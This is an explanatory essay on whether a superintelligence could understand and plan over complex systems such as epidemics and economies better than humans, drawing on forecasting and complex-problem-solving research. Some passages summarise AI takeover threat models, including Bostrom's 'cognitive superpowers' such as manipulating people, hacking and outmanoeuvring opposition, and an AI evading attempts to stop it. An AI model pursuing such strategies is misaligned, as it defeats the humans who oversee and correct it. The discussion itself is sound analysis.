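# Could a superintelligence understand and plan over real-world complexity better than any human can comprehend?

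## What exactly is being claimed?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans in almost every cognitive task. The claim is that it would understand large, interconnected systems such as economies, epidemics and politics better than people do, and could devise plans across them that people could neither produce nor follow. Some hope this would lead to better-run firms and governments, while others fear a machine that could outmanoeuvre every attempt to stop it. Sceptics doubt that there is much to gain, because they think the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans to work.

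The claim now appears in business and in legislation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, Altman included. Altman added that early versions might be only a couple of years away, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

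### Origins of the idea

The oldest version of the claim dates from 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could analyse all of it. He wrote in the *Essay on probabilities* that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect. His model was astronomy, where Alexis Clairaut had calculated the return of Halley's comet after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows laws as strict as a planet's, so probability is partly a measure of human ignorance. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intellect he described. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos, the exponential growth of tiny errors, prevents detailed prediction after a limited time.

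Laplace's imagined intellect only predicts, but the statistician I. J. Good imagined machines that would also give practical advice. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, expected people to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Such machines could then make "useful political and economic suggestions". Good thought these would be needed because the machines' success would cause overpopulation, by ending disease, and unemployment, by making robots cheap. Good wanted a single oracle under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise, since other machines would be designing them.

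*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can "internalize the world" and simulate what would happen if they did something, whereas natural selection has to try it out in the world. Vinge, a mathematician, expected machines that ran such simulations much faster to open a gap with humans as large as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind, and suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

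The philosopher Nick Bostrom then added opponents to the problem. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that might help an AI to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to that chapter, describes one of them, strategizing, as the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The other five are improving its own intelligence, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom judges all six relative to other agents' abilities, so an ability might stop counting as a superpower once rivals have it too. Unlike the planets in an astronomer's forecast, people resist plans they dislike, and from Bostrom onwards the problem includes that resistance.

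### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be, but none of those discussed here implies that it knows everything. Bostrom's definition, which *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats as the first premise of his book's argument, requires a system to surpass humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Sanders and Casar require only that it match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A 2026 OpenAI policy paper, as reported in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, requires it to outperform the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. Heninger and Johnson go furthest, allowing unlimited computing power and memory within the laws of physics. Their definition is useful because anything beyond the abilities of such a mind is also beyond those of every lesser one.

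A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by studying each part separately. This is because of delays and feedback, in which an effect alters its own cause. A mechanical watch has many parts but is not complex in this sense, since a watchmaker can work out what it will do by following the gears. An economy is complex because it has no similar chain of parts that someone could follow to predict what it will do.

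A world model is whatever a person or machine uses internally to predict the effects of an action. It might consist of equations, mental pictures or the numerical settings of a neural network. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives the example of a firefighter who has to lift someone out of a difficult spot. The firefighter imagines attaching the harness at different points and considers whether the forces would injure the person.

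A plan is a set of actions chosen to reach a goal, including rules for responding to events. Closing the schools on Monday is one action, and a plan would also cover what to do if infections keep rising afterwards. The horizon of a plan or a forecast is how far ahead it reaches.

### An example: containing an epidemic

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches a country of fifty million people, and the government wants to contain it while losing as little income as possible. It can restrict travel, close schools and workplaces, pay people to stay at home, buy tests and vaccines, and decide what to tell the public. The outcome depends on how many people are infected or immune, how often they meet, how many hospital beds have staff, how many firms can survive a month without sales, and how much citizens trust the government. Each of these factors affects several others, at very different speeds.

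| Feedback | How it works | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Each infected person infects others, until immunity or caution slows the spread | Days |
| Fear and fatigue | Rising deaths keep people at home; falling deaths bring them out again | Weeks |
| Hospital strain | Full wards and sick staff raise the death rate, which feeds fear | Weeks |
| Lost wages | Closures cut incomes, and people who need money go to work while ill | Weeks to months |
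| Business failure | Firms without sales default, banks lend less and more firms fail | Months |
| Trust | A measure that visibly fails makes people less willing to obey the next one | Months |
| Schooling | Closures reduce contacts now and may lower pupils' later earnings, and so tax revenue | Years |

Even one delay can mislead a planner badly. Suppose infections double every four days and patients reach hospital twelve days after infection. The government imposes a lockdown on a day when hospitals admit 100 patients, and new infections stop growing at once. Admissions will still double three times, to 800 a day, because the people who will fill those beds already carry the virus. The lockdown will seem to be failing for almost two weeks, even though it worked immediately. A minister who judges it by the hospital figures may order more closures, whose economic cost arrives months later,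 when the epidemic may already be shrinking.

A good plan for this country would therefore consist largely of rules. Under these rules, the government might close secondary schools in any region where infections rise above one threshold and reopen them when infections fall below another, starting and stopping wage support at the same thresholds. The plan would also have to cover what the government does if a neighbouring country follows a different policy, or if the opposition campaigns against the closures.

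### Four claims in one

The claim about superintelligence, applied to the epidemic, is really four claims. The modelling claim is that the AI's estimates of infections, deaths and unemployment under each policy would be more accurate than anyone else's. The planning claim is that it would find a better set of measures. The margin claim is that the improvement would be large enough to matter, in lives or in money. The opacity claim is that the health minister and the minister's advisers could not understand why the plan works, or check that it does. People often argue for one of these claims and then write as if they had established the rest.

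A system can predict well without being able to plan well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of the stock market in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The market forecasts the short-term prices of a huge range of companies better than any individual can, but it has no plan for any of them. The same gap exists for superforecasters, people with a record of ranking among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments. Sotala recounts that they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. One question was whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile by a certain date. A superforecaster could answer it well without having any idea how to prevent the launch, or any power to try.

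The two are also graded differently. Yudkowsky and Soares split intelligence into predicting and steering, and point out that a prediction can be graded against what actually happens. The scoring rule needs some care. Suppose an adviser is 80 per cent sure that the hospitals will fill. If the score is simply the probability that the adviser gave to whatever then happened, an honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while falsely claiming certainty scores 0.8. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest answer has the highest average score. Steering has no equivalent test, because one plan is better than another only relative to a stated goal. Two planners with identical and perfect models of the epidemic may recommend different policies because one puts more weight on deaths and the other puts more weight on lost income.

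Not everyone accepts that prediction and steering belong under one word. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares merge understanding with acting and so build their conclusion into their premise. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a commentary on their book, accepts the distinction but argues that AI could become much better at predicting without gaining much more desire to do anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction itself requires steering, such as designing experiments and changing course when they go wrong. They have a point, because nobody can learn how fast a virus spreads without deciding whom to test. But this shows only that a good forecaster must plan its own enquiries. Planning a country's response to the virus is a much bigger job, and the modelling claim could be true of a system that never attempts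 it.

Skill at planning can also exist without much understanding of the world. Stockfish, a chess program, plans moves better than any human but has no model of anything outside the game. A government with a mediocre epidemic model and a rule for acting quickly might handle an epidemic better than one with superb forecasts and a cabinet that is slow to decide.

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that leave little margin above human performance. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, and others are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. Parts of the epidemic may fall at either end. Anyone can see that infected people should stay at home, and perhaps nobody can say which week a new variant will appear. A superintelligence's advantage would be in the tasks between these extremes. Sotala cautions that the existence of limits to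 prediction does not show that humans are anywhere near them.

A superior answer can be easy to understand, even though opacity is the claim people most readily assume. Good described an early example, in which a computer program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. The sides OA and OB match and so does the angle between them, so the two triangles are congruent and the base angles must be equal. Good counted this among the machine proofs that were better than anything the programmers would have thought of, and a schoolchild can follow it. Similarly, a policy such as "test the sewage before you test the people" might take unusual insight to find but only one sentence to explain. People might fail to predict such moves, a condition known as Vingean unpredictability, and still understand afterwards why each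 one made sense.

At the other extreme, some plans have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has a reply to every possible response, then a reply to every response to that, and so on. The only full justification is the enormous tree of moves. They contrast an AI adviser, which can explain that selling a product at a loss will win market share, with an AI chief executive whose strategy people would have to follow blindly. They see little or no evidence that strategies like the chief executive's work in the real world. Good noted that people tend to speak of a machine's "judgement" when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, but a decision that nobody fully understands can still be wrong.

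### Better than whom?

The phrase "better than any human" doesn't specify which humans, or how much help they have. The easiest standard to beat is one person working unaided. Good used that standard in 1965 when he defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage Vinge quotes, as one far beyond the intellectual activities of any person "however clever". This is a low standard for a task like the epidemic, which no single person manages alone. Vinge thought in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any existing written intelligence test. Barak and Edelman observe that a group of people with internet-connected computers can outdo any single human at almost any intellectual task. National budgets and vaccination campaigns already exceed what one mind can hold in detail, so a plan that no individual could fully comprehend would not be new.

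An organised team with computers would be harder for a superintelligence to outperform than a single person. The health ministry has epidemiologists and simulation software, the treasury has its economic models, and regional officials know which hospitals are short of nurses. But departments guard their information and meetings take time, which are problems a single person doesn't have. I. J. Good thought machines would have an advantage here because they could exchange information directly and act as one, while human committees rely on speech, which is slow.

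The hardest comparison is with assisted humans, meaning people who work with AI tools as well as ordinary computers. Barak and Edelman argue that this comparison is the one that matters for any contest between people and machines. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive who uses AIs as engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. OpenAI's definition of superintelligence already assumes that the AI-run firm would win. Barak and Edelman doubt that this firm would have a decisive edge, because they expect AI to help most with work that people can evaluate piece by piece.

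This opponent also gets stronger as its tools improve, while the people contribute a smaller share of the thinking. In the limit, the ministry's AI drafts the whole epidemic plan, a minister signs it, and the comparison is between two AI systems. Whether the minister's side can keep up then depends heavily on the opacity claim. If the best plan is easy to grasp once somebody has stated it, a government with a comparable and honest AI adviser can adopt it, and the superintelligence keeps little more than a head start. If nobody can follow or check the plan, the government must either trust its adviser blindly or settle for a worse plan that it understands.

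## How well do people understand and steer complex systems?

How much a superintelligence could improve on human planning depends on how good human planning already is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by giving people simulated towns, factories and breweries to run. Most players did badly and tended to make the same mistakes. But nearly all of them worked alone or weren't allowed to talk to each other, unlike people who run real towns or breweries.

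### The limits of one mind

Young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in mind at once, according to *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory. To understand a complex system, a person also has to see how the items affect one another. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) tested this ability in 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical graphs.

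Each participant looked at bar charts of invented data and completed a sentence describing them. A chart with two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A third variable, such as icing, might change the size of that difference, and a fourth might change the effect of the icing. Accuracy fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, participants did no better than chance. Some said "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment.

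People can still solve problems with more than four variables. Halford and colleagues chose unfamiliar problems that forced people to consider every variable together. In ordinary life people get round the limit by grouping things, as when a baker treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step. A health minister can think of "the hospitals" in the same way. But a group hides whatever happens inside it, such as nurses catching the virus from patients. The University of Queensland's *How much information too much information* (2005) adds that overloaded workers may simplify their task, leave something out and make the wrong decision.

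### Running a town and a brewery

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied what people do when a problem far exceeds these limits. In a lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (Dörner, 1983), he remarked that people who write to newspapers about politics usually think they could do better than the politicians, so his group let people try in simulations. Some players ran Tanaland, a fictional developing country in Africa, and others became mayor of Lohhausen, a small town. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) reports that the Lohhausen simulation had more than 2,000 variables and that the student mayors governed the town for ten simulated years in about ten hours.

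Dörner compared the best and worst mayors and found that the worst behaved like a repair service, dealing with whatever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as a worse one appeared. The best mayors worked out what they wanted, stayed with a subject for longer and supported each main decision with several smaller ones. They also stopped more often to think about their own methods. Across the simulations, some struggling players became aggressive. One group responded to a fall in factory output by threatening to execute workers for sabotage.

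It is hard to tell from this comparison whether muddled thinking made the town fail or the failing town muddled the mayor's thinking, since a mayor whose town is falling apart has more emergencies to jump between. Dörner reports that good and bad players asked similar questions at the start and differed only later, which fits either explanation. A blog post, *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), also criticises the experiments because the experimenters seem to have had a lot of influence over which behaviour succeeded. A computer calculated the results in Lohhausen, so nobody could simply favour a player, but the designers did choose the equations. Lohhausen also had too many variables for anyone to work out the best way to run the town, so the scores show that some players did better than others but not how far they all were from the best result.

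The beer game avoids much of this difficulty because it is far simpler. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the next player down the chain and order more beer from the next player up, and deliveries take several weeks. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. The players want to keep the team's total costs low, but they may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

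Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 of these games, whose 44 players included students and business executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. The small rise in demand grew as it passed up the chain, and orders at the factories reached an average peak of 32 cases a week, although customers never wanted more than eight. Players ran out of beer, ordered too much and then paid to store the excess. Sterman had records of about 48 games but discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. Players tended to do slightly worse in the discarded games, so the published result, if anything, overstates how well people played.

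### The common errors

The main error in the beer game is ignoring delays. Sterman compares it to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived yet. He found that a short formula described most players' orders well:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Suppose a factory is 12 cases short, new beer takes three weeks to arrive, and α is 1. A player with a β of 1 orders 12 extra cases once, while a player with a β of 0 orders 12 extra cases three weeks in a row and ends up with 36. The best value of β in Sterman's simulations was 1, and the players' average was 0.34.

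Most players didn't realise that they had caused the trouble. When Sterman's team asked them to draw what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the true figures. Many thought they would have done better with a better forecast of demand. But a manager who forgets the beer already ordered but not yet delivered will order too much even with a perfect forecast. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was, and orders still swung more and more widely along the chain. The players had information that would have improved their forecasts, but predicting demand better wasn't enough for them to steer the chain well.

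Dörner's bad mayors also made the mistake of treating side effects as separate problems. The ruler of a country like Tanaland might improve medical care by building clinics, so that fewer children die and the population grows. If food then runs short, a repair-service ruler will see a farming problem and perhaps drill wells, without connecting the shortage to the clinics. A good plan would have paid for the clinics and the extra food together. The government in the epidemic example makes the same mistake if its closures raise unemployment and it treats the rise as bad luck and hands it to another department.

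People also tend to extend trends in straight lines. Suppose infections start at 100 and double every four days. Someone who sees them reach 200 and expects another 100 every four days will predict 900 infections on day 32, when there would actually be 25,600. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, found a related error in an even simpler task, which involved no feedback or delay. They gave MIT business students a graph of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw how much water was in it over time. More than half the students had first degrees in technical subjects.

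In the easiest version, the tub starts with 100 litres and drains at 50 litres a second. The tap alternates between 75 litres a second for four seconds and 25 for the next four, so the water repeatedly rises steadily to 200 litres and falls steadily back to 100. The average score was 77 per cent, and about a fifth of the students failed to show the water rising whenever more was flowing in than out. When the flow from the tap rose and fell gradually, the average dropped to 48 per cent. About half the students drew sharp corners where the water level should have curved smoothly. Many people seem to copy the shape of the inflow instead of adding up the water. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the correct equations and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

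A third task added a delay. A factory's orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 a week, but the factory needs four weeks to increase production, so its stock falls by 4,000 items. To replace them, it must produce more than 11,000 a week for a while, for instance 12,000 for four weeks. Only 44 per cent of the students drew production rising above 11,000, and 89 per cent drew either no such rise or one of the wrong size.

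### Does this apply to experienced managers?

These students had about ten minutes, no pay and an artificial puzzle, so their results may understate how well people handle real systems, such as filling a bathtub. Booth Sweeney and Sterman reply that managers and officials usually meet such problems as graphs and spreadsheets too. In a later experiment, reported in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker paid 79 German business students according to their results and put them under little time pressure. They still averaged only 49 per cent on a set of similar tasks.

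Strohhecker also asked whether this misunderstanding explains why people manage stocks badly. His students ran a simulated pump factory for 26 weeks. Those who understood accumulation better did somewhat better, but the connection almost disappeared once he allowed for intelligence and knowledge of economics. The bathtub error may therefore matter less in practice than it seems to. Dörner's group had found that intelligence tests did not predict who would be a good mayor, but Strohhecker cites later studies with better tests that found a moderately strong relationship. These findings give some support to the idea that a more intelligent planner would do better, although human intelligence varies little compared with the gap that people imagine between humans and a superintelligence.

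Practice on one problem doesn't necessarily help with another. More than half of Booth Sweeney and Sterman's students had already played the beer game, and they scored 46 per cent on the factory task against 33 per cent for the others. But they seem to have scored higher because they remembered that production goes up and down, and they were no better at making the extra production match the lost stock. Dörner and Funke likewise report that training in one experiment helped people learn about a system without helping them control it. Conversely, people in experiments with a simulated sugar factory could control production well without being able to explain how it worked, so a good human planner may be opaque too.

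There is little direct evidence on experienced managers. Sterman's players included senior executives from a computer company, but he analysed them together with the students. Strohhecker knew of no study that tested whether students are a good substitute for managers in this kind of task. Dörner and Güss (2022), in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, describe 24 errors that people made in three simulations but leave the comparison of managers with students to future research. *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, a survey of beer-game experiments, describes managers as neglecting pending orders, but its evidence comes from a game.

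Real industries show the same pattern of swings. In American data from 1947 to 1987, output of raw materials fluctuated more than output of consumer goods, much as the factory's orders fluctuated more than the retailer's. Sterman suggests that real managers often don't know what everybody else has ordered, as when several developers start office blocks in the same city. He doesn't believe that they forget their own orders. If he is right, they lack information, and a cleverer manager with the same information might not do much better.

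American drug policy offers a clearer parallel, outside the laboratory, to these errors in adding up flows. Booth Sweeney and Sterman describe government surveys showing that the number of people who had ever used cocaine fell sharply from the late 1980s. That number can fall only when such people die, and it was falling faster than they were dying. In 1993 the modeller Jack Homer pointed out that the figures were impossible and estimated that the true number was still growing. Nobody in the drug-policy establishment had noticed before, and the government was using the figures as evidence that its war on drugs was working.

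### When experts can trust their intuition

Experienced people are excellent at some things but not others. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the quick and usually sound decisions of firefighters. In 2009 they published a joint account, summarised by Sotala, of when to trust an expert's intuition. They agreed that the cues an expert can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and that the expert must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

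Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. So does weather forecasting, because forecasters make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face a different puzzle each time and may never learn whether they solved it. Kahneman and Klein thought people could also develop skill when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where skill reliably improves the odds although luck decides many hands. At the other extreme, they saw almost nothing people could learn that would help them intuitively predict the future value of individual shares or long-term political events.

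Their example for politics was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert judgement. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events and compared them with what happened. After some fifteen years, the highly educated experts had proved no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. They asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But the experts might have failed because they never had the feedback they needed to learn, so their failure doesn't prove that nobody could do better.

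Tetlock's later work showed that people can forecast politics well over shorter periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the European Union before a certain date. The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year their score was 0.07, the same as someone would get by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 81 per cent.

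The superforecasters were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, and much of their success came from breaking a question into parts and considering what would make the answer yes or no. The tournament also gave them many clear questions that were soon settled, which Tetlock's earlier experts had mostly lacked. These results don't contradict the earlier study, since they provide little evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead. But they show that ordinary experts' performance is a poor guide to the best that people can do, which is why researchers now compare AI systems with superforecasters.

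### What people can do together

A vaccination campaign is too complex for one person to understand in full, but it works because people divide the job. The nurse who gives the injection doesn't need to know what the biologists who designed the vaccine know. Halford's limit on how much a person can consider at once applies to each of them, but together they can build something with far more parts than any of them could consider at once. Markets go further by coordinating people who have never met, using knowledge that nobody has gathered in one place.

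Division of labour works best when the parts can be kept fairly separate. In the beer game, four people with easy but interdependent jobs together produce a disaster. Changing the organisation might help more than finding cleverer players. The survey of beer-game experiments suggests letting everyone see stocks and sales, and shortening the delays. Groups can also combine their judgements. In Tetlock's tournament, the best method of pooling many people's forecasts was on the correct side of 50 per cent in 86 per cent of daily forecasts.

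Computer models can make up for other weaknesses. Sterman found the good ordering rule by having a computer try many settings of the formula, though a player could follow the rule with pencil and paper. Even a formula that imitated each player's habits, mistakes included, cut costs by about 5 per cent, because it did not waver from week to week as the players did. Homer's cocaine model revealed an error that a whole policy community had missed. But people build the models and choose their assumptions, and Sterman warns that modellers and consultants share many of the limits of the managers they advise.

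Organisations can also fail because people ignore rules they already have. Dörner and Güss recount how the operators at Chernobyl let the reactor fall below 10 per cent of its capacity in 1986, although it was never supposed to run below 20 per cent. They were under pressure to finish a test, and had probably broken safety rules before without harm. A superintelligence advising such an organisation would have to get people to follow its advice as well as find the right answer.

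These results confirm that "better than any human" is a weak standard for steering a complex system. A formula from 1987 isn't superintelligent, but it beats the average beer-game team by a factor of ten. It is also easy to explain, as Good's triangle proof was. Many real organisations fail to share information, use good models or follow the advice they get. A superintelligence might therefore improve on them a lot, but people could make some of the same gains by fixing these problems themselves.

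The strongest case for a large AI advantage involves problems that organisations face too rarely to learn from. A government may face a new pandemic only once in a generation, so neither the minister nor the ministry gets the practice that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary for intuitive expertise. An AI would have no more real pandemics to learn from, but it could practise on many more simulated ones. Its skill would then depend on how closely the simulations resembled the next real outbreak.

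## What could an artificial mind do that a human mind cannot?

Besides practising on simulated epidemics, an AI might have other advantages over a health minister. It could think faster, keep more in mind, know more subjects and work on many problems at once, and its owners could copy it. Each advantage removes a limit on human planners but leaves another in place.

### The machine's advantages

Faster thinking helps most in work like programming, where thinking takes up most of the time, and least where a planner has to wait for something to happen in the world. Suppose a health ministry takes ten days to analyse an outbreak and choose its measures, then waits twelve days for hospital admissions to show whether they worked. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would do the ten days' work in about a quarter of an hour, but it would still have to wait the twelve days, so the whole cycle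 would shrink only from 22 days to about 12.

Halford and colleagues found that people did no better than chance once five variables interacted. A larger working memory would remove this limit. A system with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs that might affect each other, too many for anyone to consider together. Sotala notes that ordinary computer models already track thousands or tens of thousands of variables, so people with computers already have part of this advantage. But somebody has to build each model and decide what goes into it. An AI might combine what it knows about viruses, wages and elections into a new model whenever it needed one, though Sotala expects this to take far more memory and computing power than existing models use. It would also need data on how strongly each variable affects the others.

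Breadth of knowledge matters because specialists otherwise have to explain their subjects to one another. An epidemiologist and an economist may each brief a minister on an epidemic without realising that sick pay affects the spread of the virus. A single system that knew both subjects could see the connection on its own. It would still not know things that nobody has written down, such as which hospital manager exaggerates shortages.

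Copying removes the cost of training each new expert. An epidemiologist needs many years of education, and another one needs the same years again, but a trained AI can be running on a thousand computers as soon as they have the file. The copies also share the same mistakes, which makes them less useful as a crowd. Suppose that each forecaster's average squared error is v, that their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

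v × (r + (1 − r) / n)

Averaging 100 forecasts cuts the squared error by 99 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only about 10 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for copies of one system.

Copies can still divide up a job. The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate whether tests on the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's remains would find the poison polonium. Flack first asked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years, then who might have poisoned Arafat, and then whether somebody might have contaminated the body later. Sotala suggests that an AI could investigate all such questions at once while another process kept track of the main one. Human teams already gain from sharing work. In the first year of Tetlock's tournament, forecasters in teams beat similar forecasters working alone by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points. But some steps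 have to wait for others, and people or programs working in parallel can interfere with each other.

The last advantage is that an AI can learn from more cases than a person can. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. In 2022 they expected future AIs to train on about a trillion tokens, which would take that worker 500,000 years to read. (They give the figure as five million, apparently because of a division error.) However, people seem to learn more from each page, since doctors become competent after reading a tiny fraction of this amount. Some of the AI's extra experience therefore only makes up for learning less from each page.

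An AI can also get feedback from records, without acting in the world. Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up, and Sotala thinks an AI could do the same with the huge number of conversations posted online. This partly answers the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's objection that an AI would need to interact with the world for a long time to gain knowledge. But the records of a lockdown show only how people behaved during it, not what they would have done if the schools had stayed open, which is what a planner most needs to know.

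### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, in roughly the way that humans are cleverer than other animals.

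Barak and Edelman accept the first two, which they compare to a faster processor and to many processors running in parallel, but they object that quality "is not well defined". They argue from universality, a basic result in the theory of computing. Even a grid of simple cells, each following a fixed rule about its neighbours, can carry out any computation that a supercomputer can, given enough cells and time. Past a certain threshold, all machines can compute the same things, and only the resources of the whole system limit what it achieves. Barak and Edelman think humans crossed a similar threshold, helped by language, printing and the internet. On this view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more earlier work, and he need not have been cleverer. If they are right, a superintelligence would have no kind of thought that is beyond humanity in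 principle.

One reply is that some calculations a person could do "in principle" are very long. At one step a second, a person with a pencil would need about 32,000 years to reproduce a computation of a trillion steps. The person could also carry out every step without understanding the computation, just as a clerk can multiply two numbers without knowing what they measure.

The other reply is that universality concerns which programs a machine could run, whereas its results depend on the program it is running. Suppose a government can open or close the schools in each of 40 regions, which gives about 1.1 trillion combinations. A planner that tries them all would gain little from speed, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more regions in the same time. Suppose another planner notices that the regions form four groups of ten with almost no travel between them.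 It can solve each group separately and try only 4,096 combinations in total. The second planner has a better method, which suggests a workable definition of quality as getting better answers from the same amount of computation.

Sotala gives some reasons to think the difference is real. Adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a human brain would not enlarge the brain's working memory. Differences in working memory between people may partly reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is more like a difference in software. Sotala also cites Yudkowsky's point that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Brain size can change quickly under natural selection, so if size were all that mattered, humans should have evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors much faster.

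The chimpanzee comparison is weaker than it looks. Barak and Edelman argue that humans' ability to pass on knowledge may matter more than the gap between individual minds. There may also have been only one threshold to cross. The example of the 40 regions doesn't depend on chimpanzees, but it is a weak argument for a lasting advantage because the slower planner can also use the four groups once somebody has pointed them out.

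### Sotala's case for room above the human level

Sotala asks how far AI could exceed human experts, starting from research on how experts think. Novices don't know which facts matter, so they deliberate over many options and often choose badly. An experienced firefighter usually recognises the type of fire and knows at once what to do. If the fire is unfamiliar, the firefighter imagines how it started and what would follow from each action. Sotala therefore treats expertise as pattern recognition and mental simulation, and considers whether a machine could do each better than people.

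According to Klein, people can usually simulate only about three causes and six steps from one state to the next. One of Klein's examples was a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict the effects of Poland's move from socialism to a market economy. The professor expected unemployment to rise from below 1 per cent to perhaps 10 per cent, starting after about six months. Less expert people named only two of these variables, ran no simulation and mostly relied on ideology.

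The professor's forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was less willing to close unproductive factories than it had claimed. Sotala suggests that the next version of such a model could include the government's caution. A machine could keep a very large model of this kind, and check and correct each part as results came in. Superforecasters seem unable to do this with their own reasoning. One weighed Saudi Arabia's cash reserves, its social spending and oil drilling in North America to predict whether the country would agree to cut production, and concluded that the answer "feels no-ish, 80%". The forecast was good, but nobody could inspect the calculation behind it.

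Even so, the Polish example only partly supports Sotala. Three variables were enough for a good forecast, and the main error came from misjudging what a few politicians would do. A planner with a thousand variables might have made the same mistake. Sotala's evidence from the tournament is stronger. Superforecasters distinguished between probabilities as close as 3 and 4 per cent, and their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5 per cent. These small distinctions therefore carried information, and a machine that weighed more considerations might refine its forecasts further.

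For pattern recognition, Sotala points to programs that find regularities no human expert would look for. One study used people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities more accurately than their friends did, but the margin was small, and a stable personality is easier to judge than someone's behaviour in a crisis. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so other subjects that seem unpredictable to people may just need a better theory. However, forecasters also needed many more measurements to improve their predictions.

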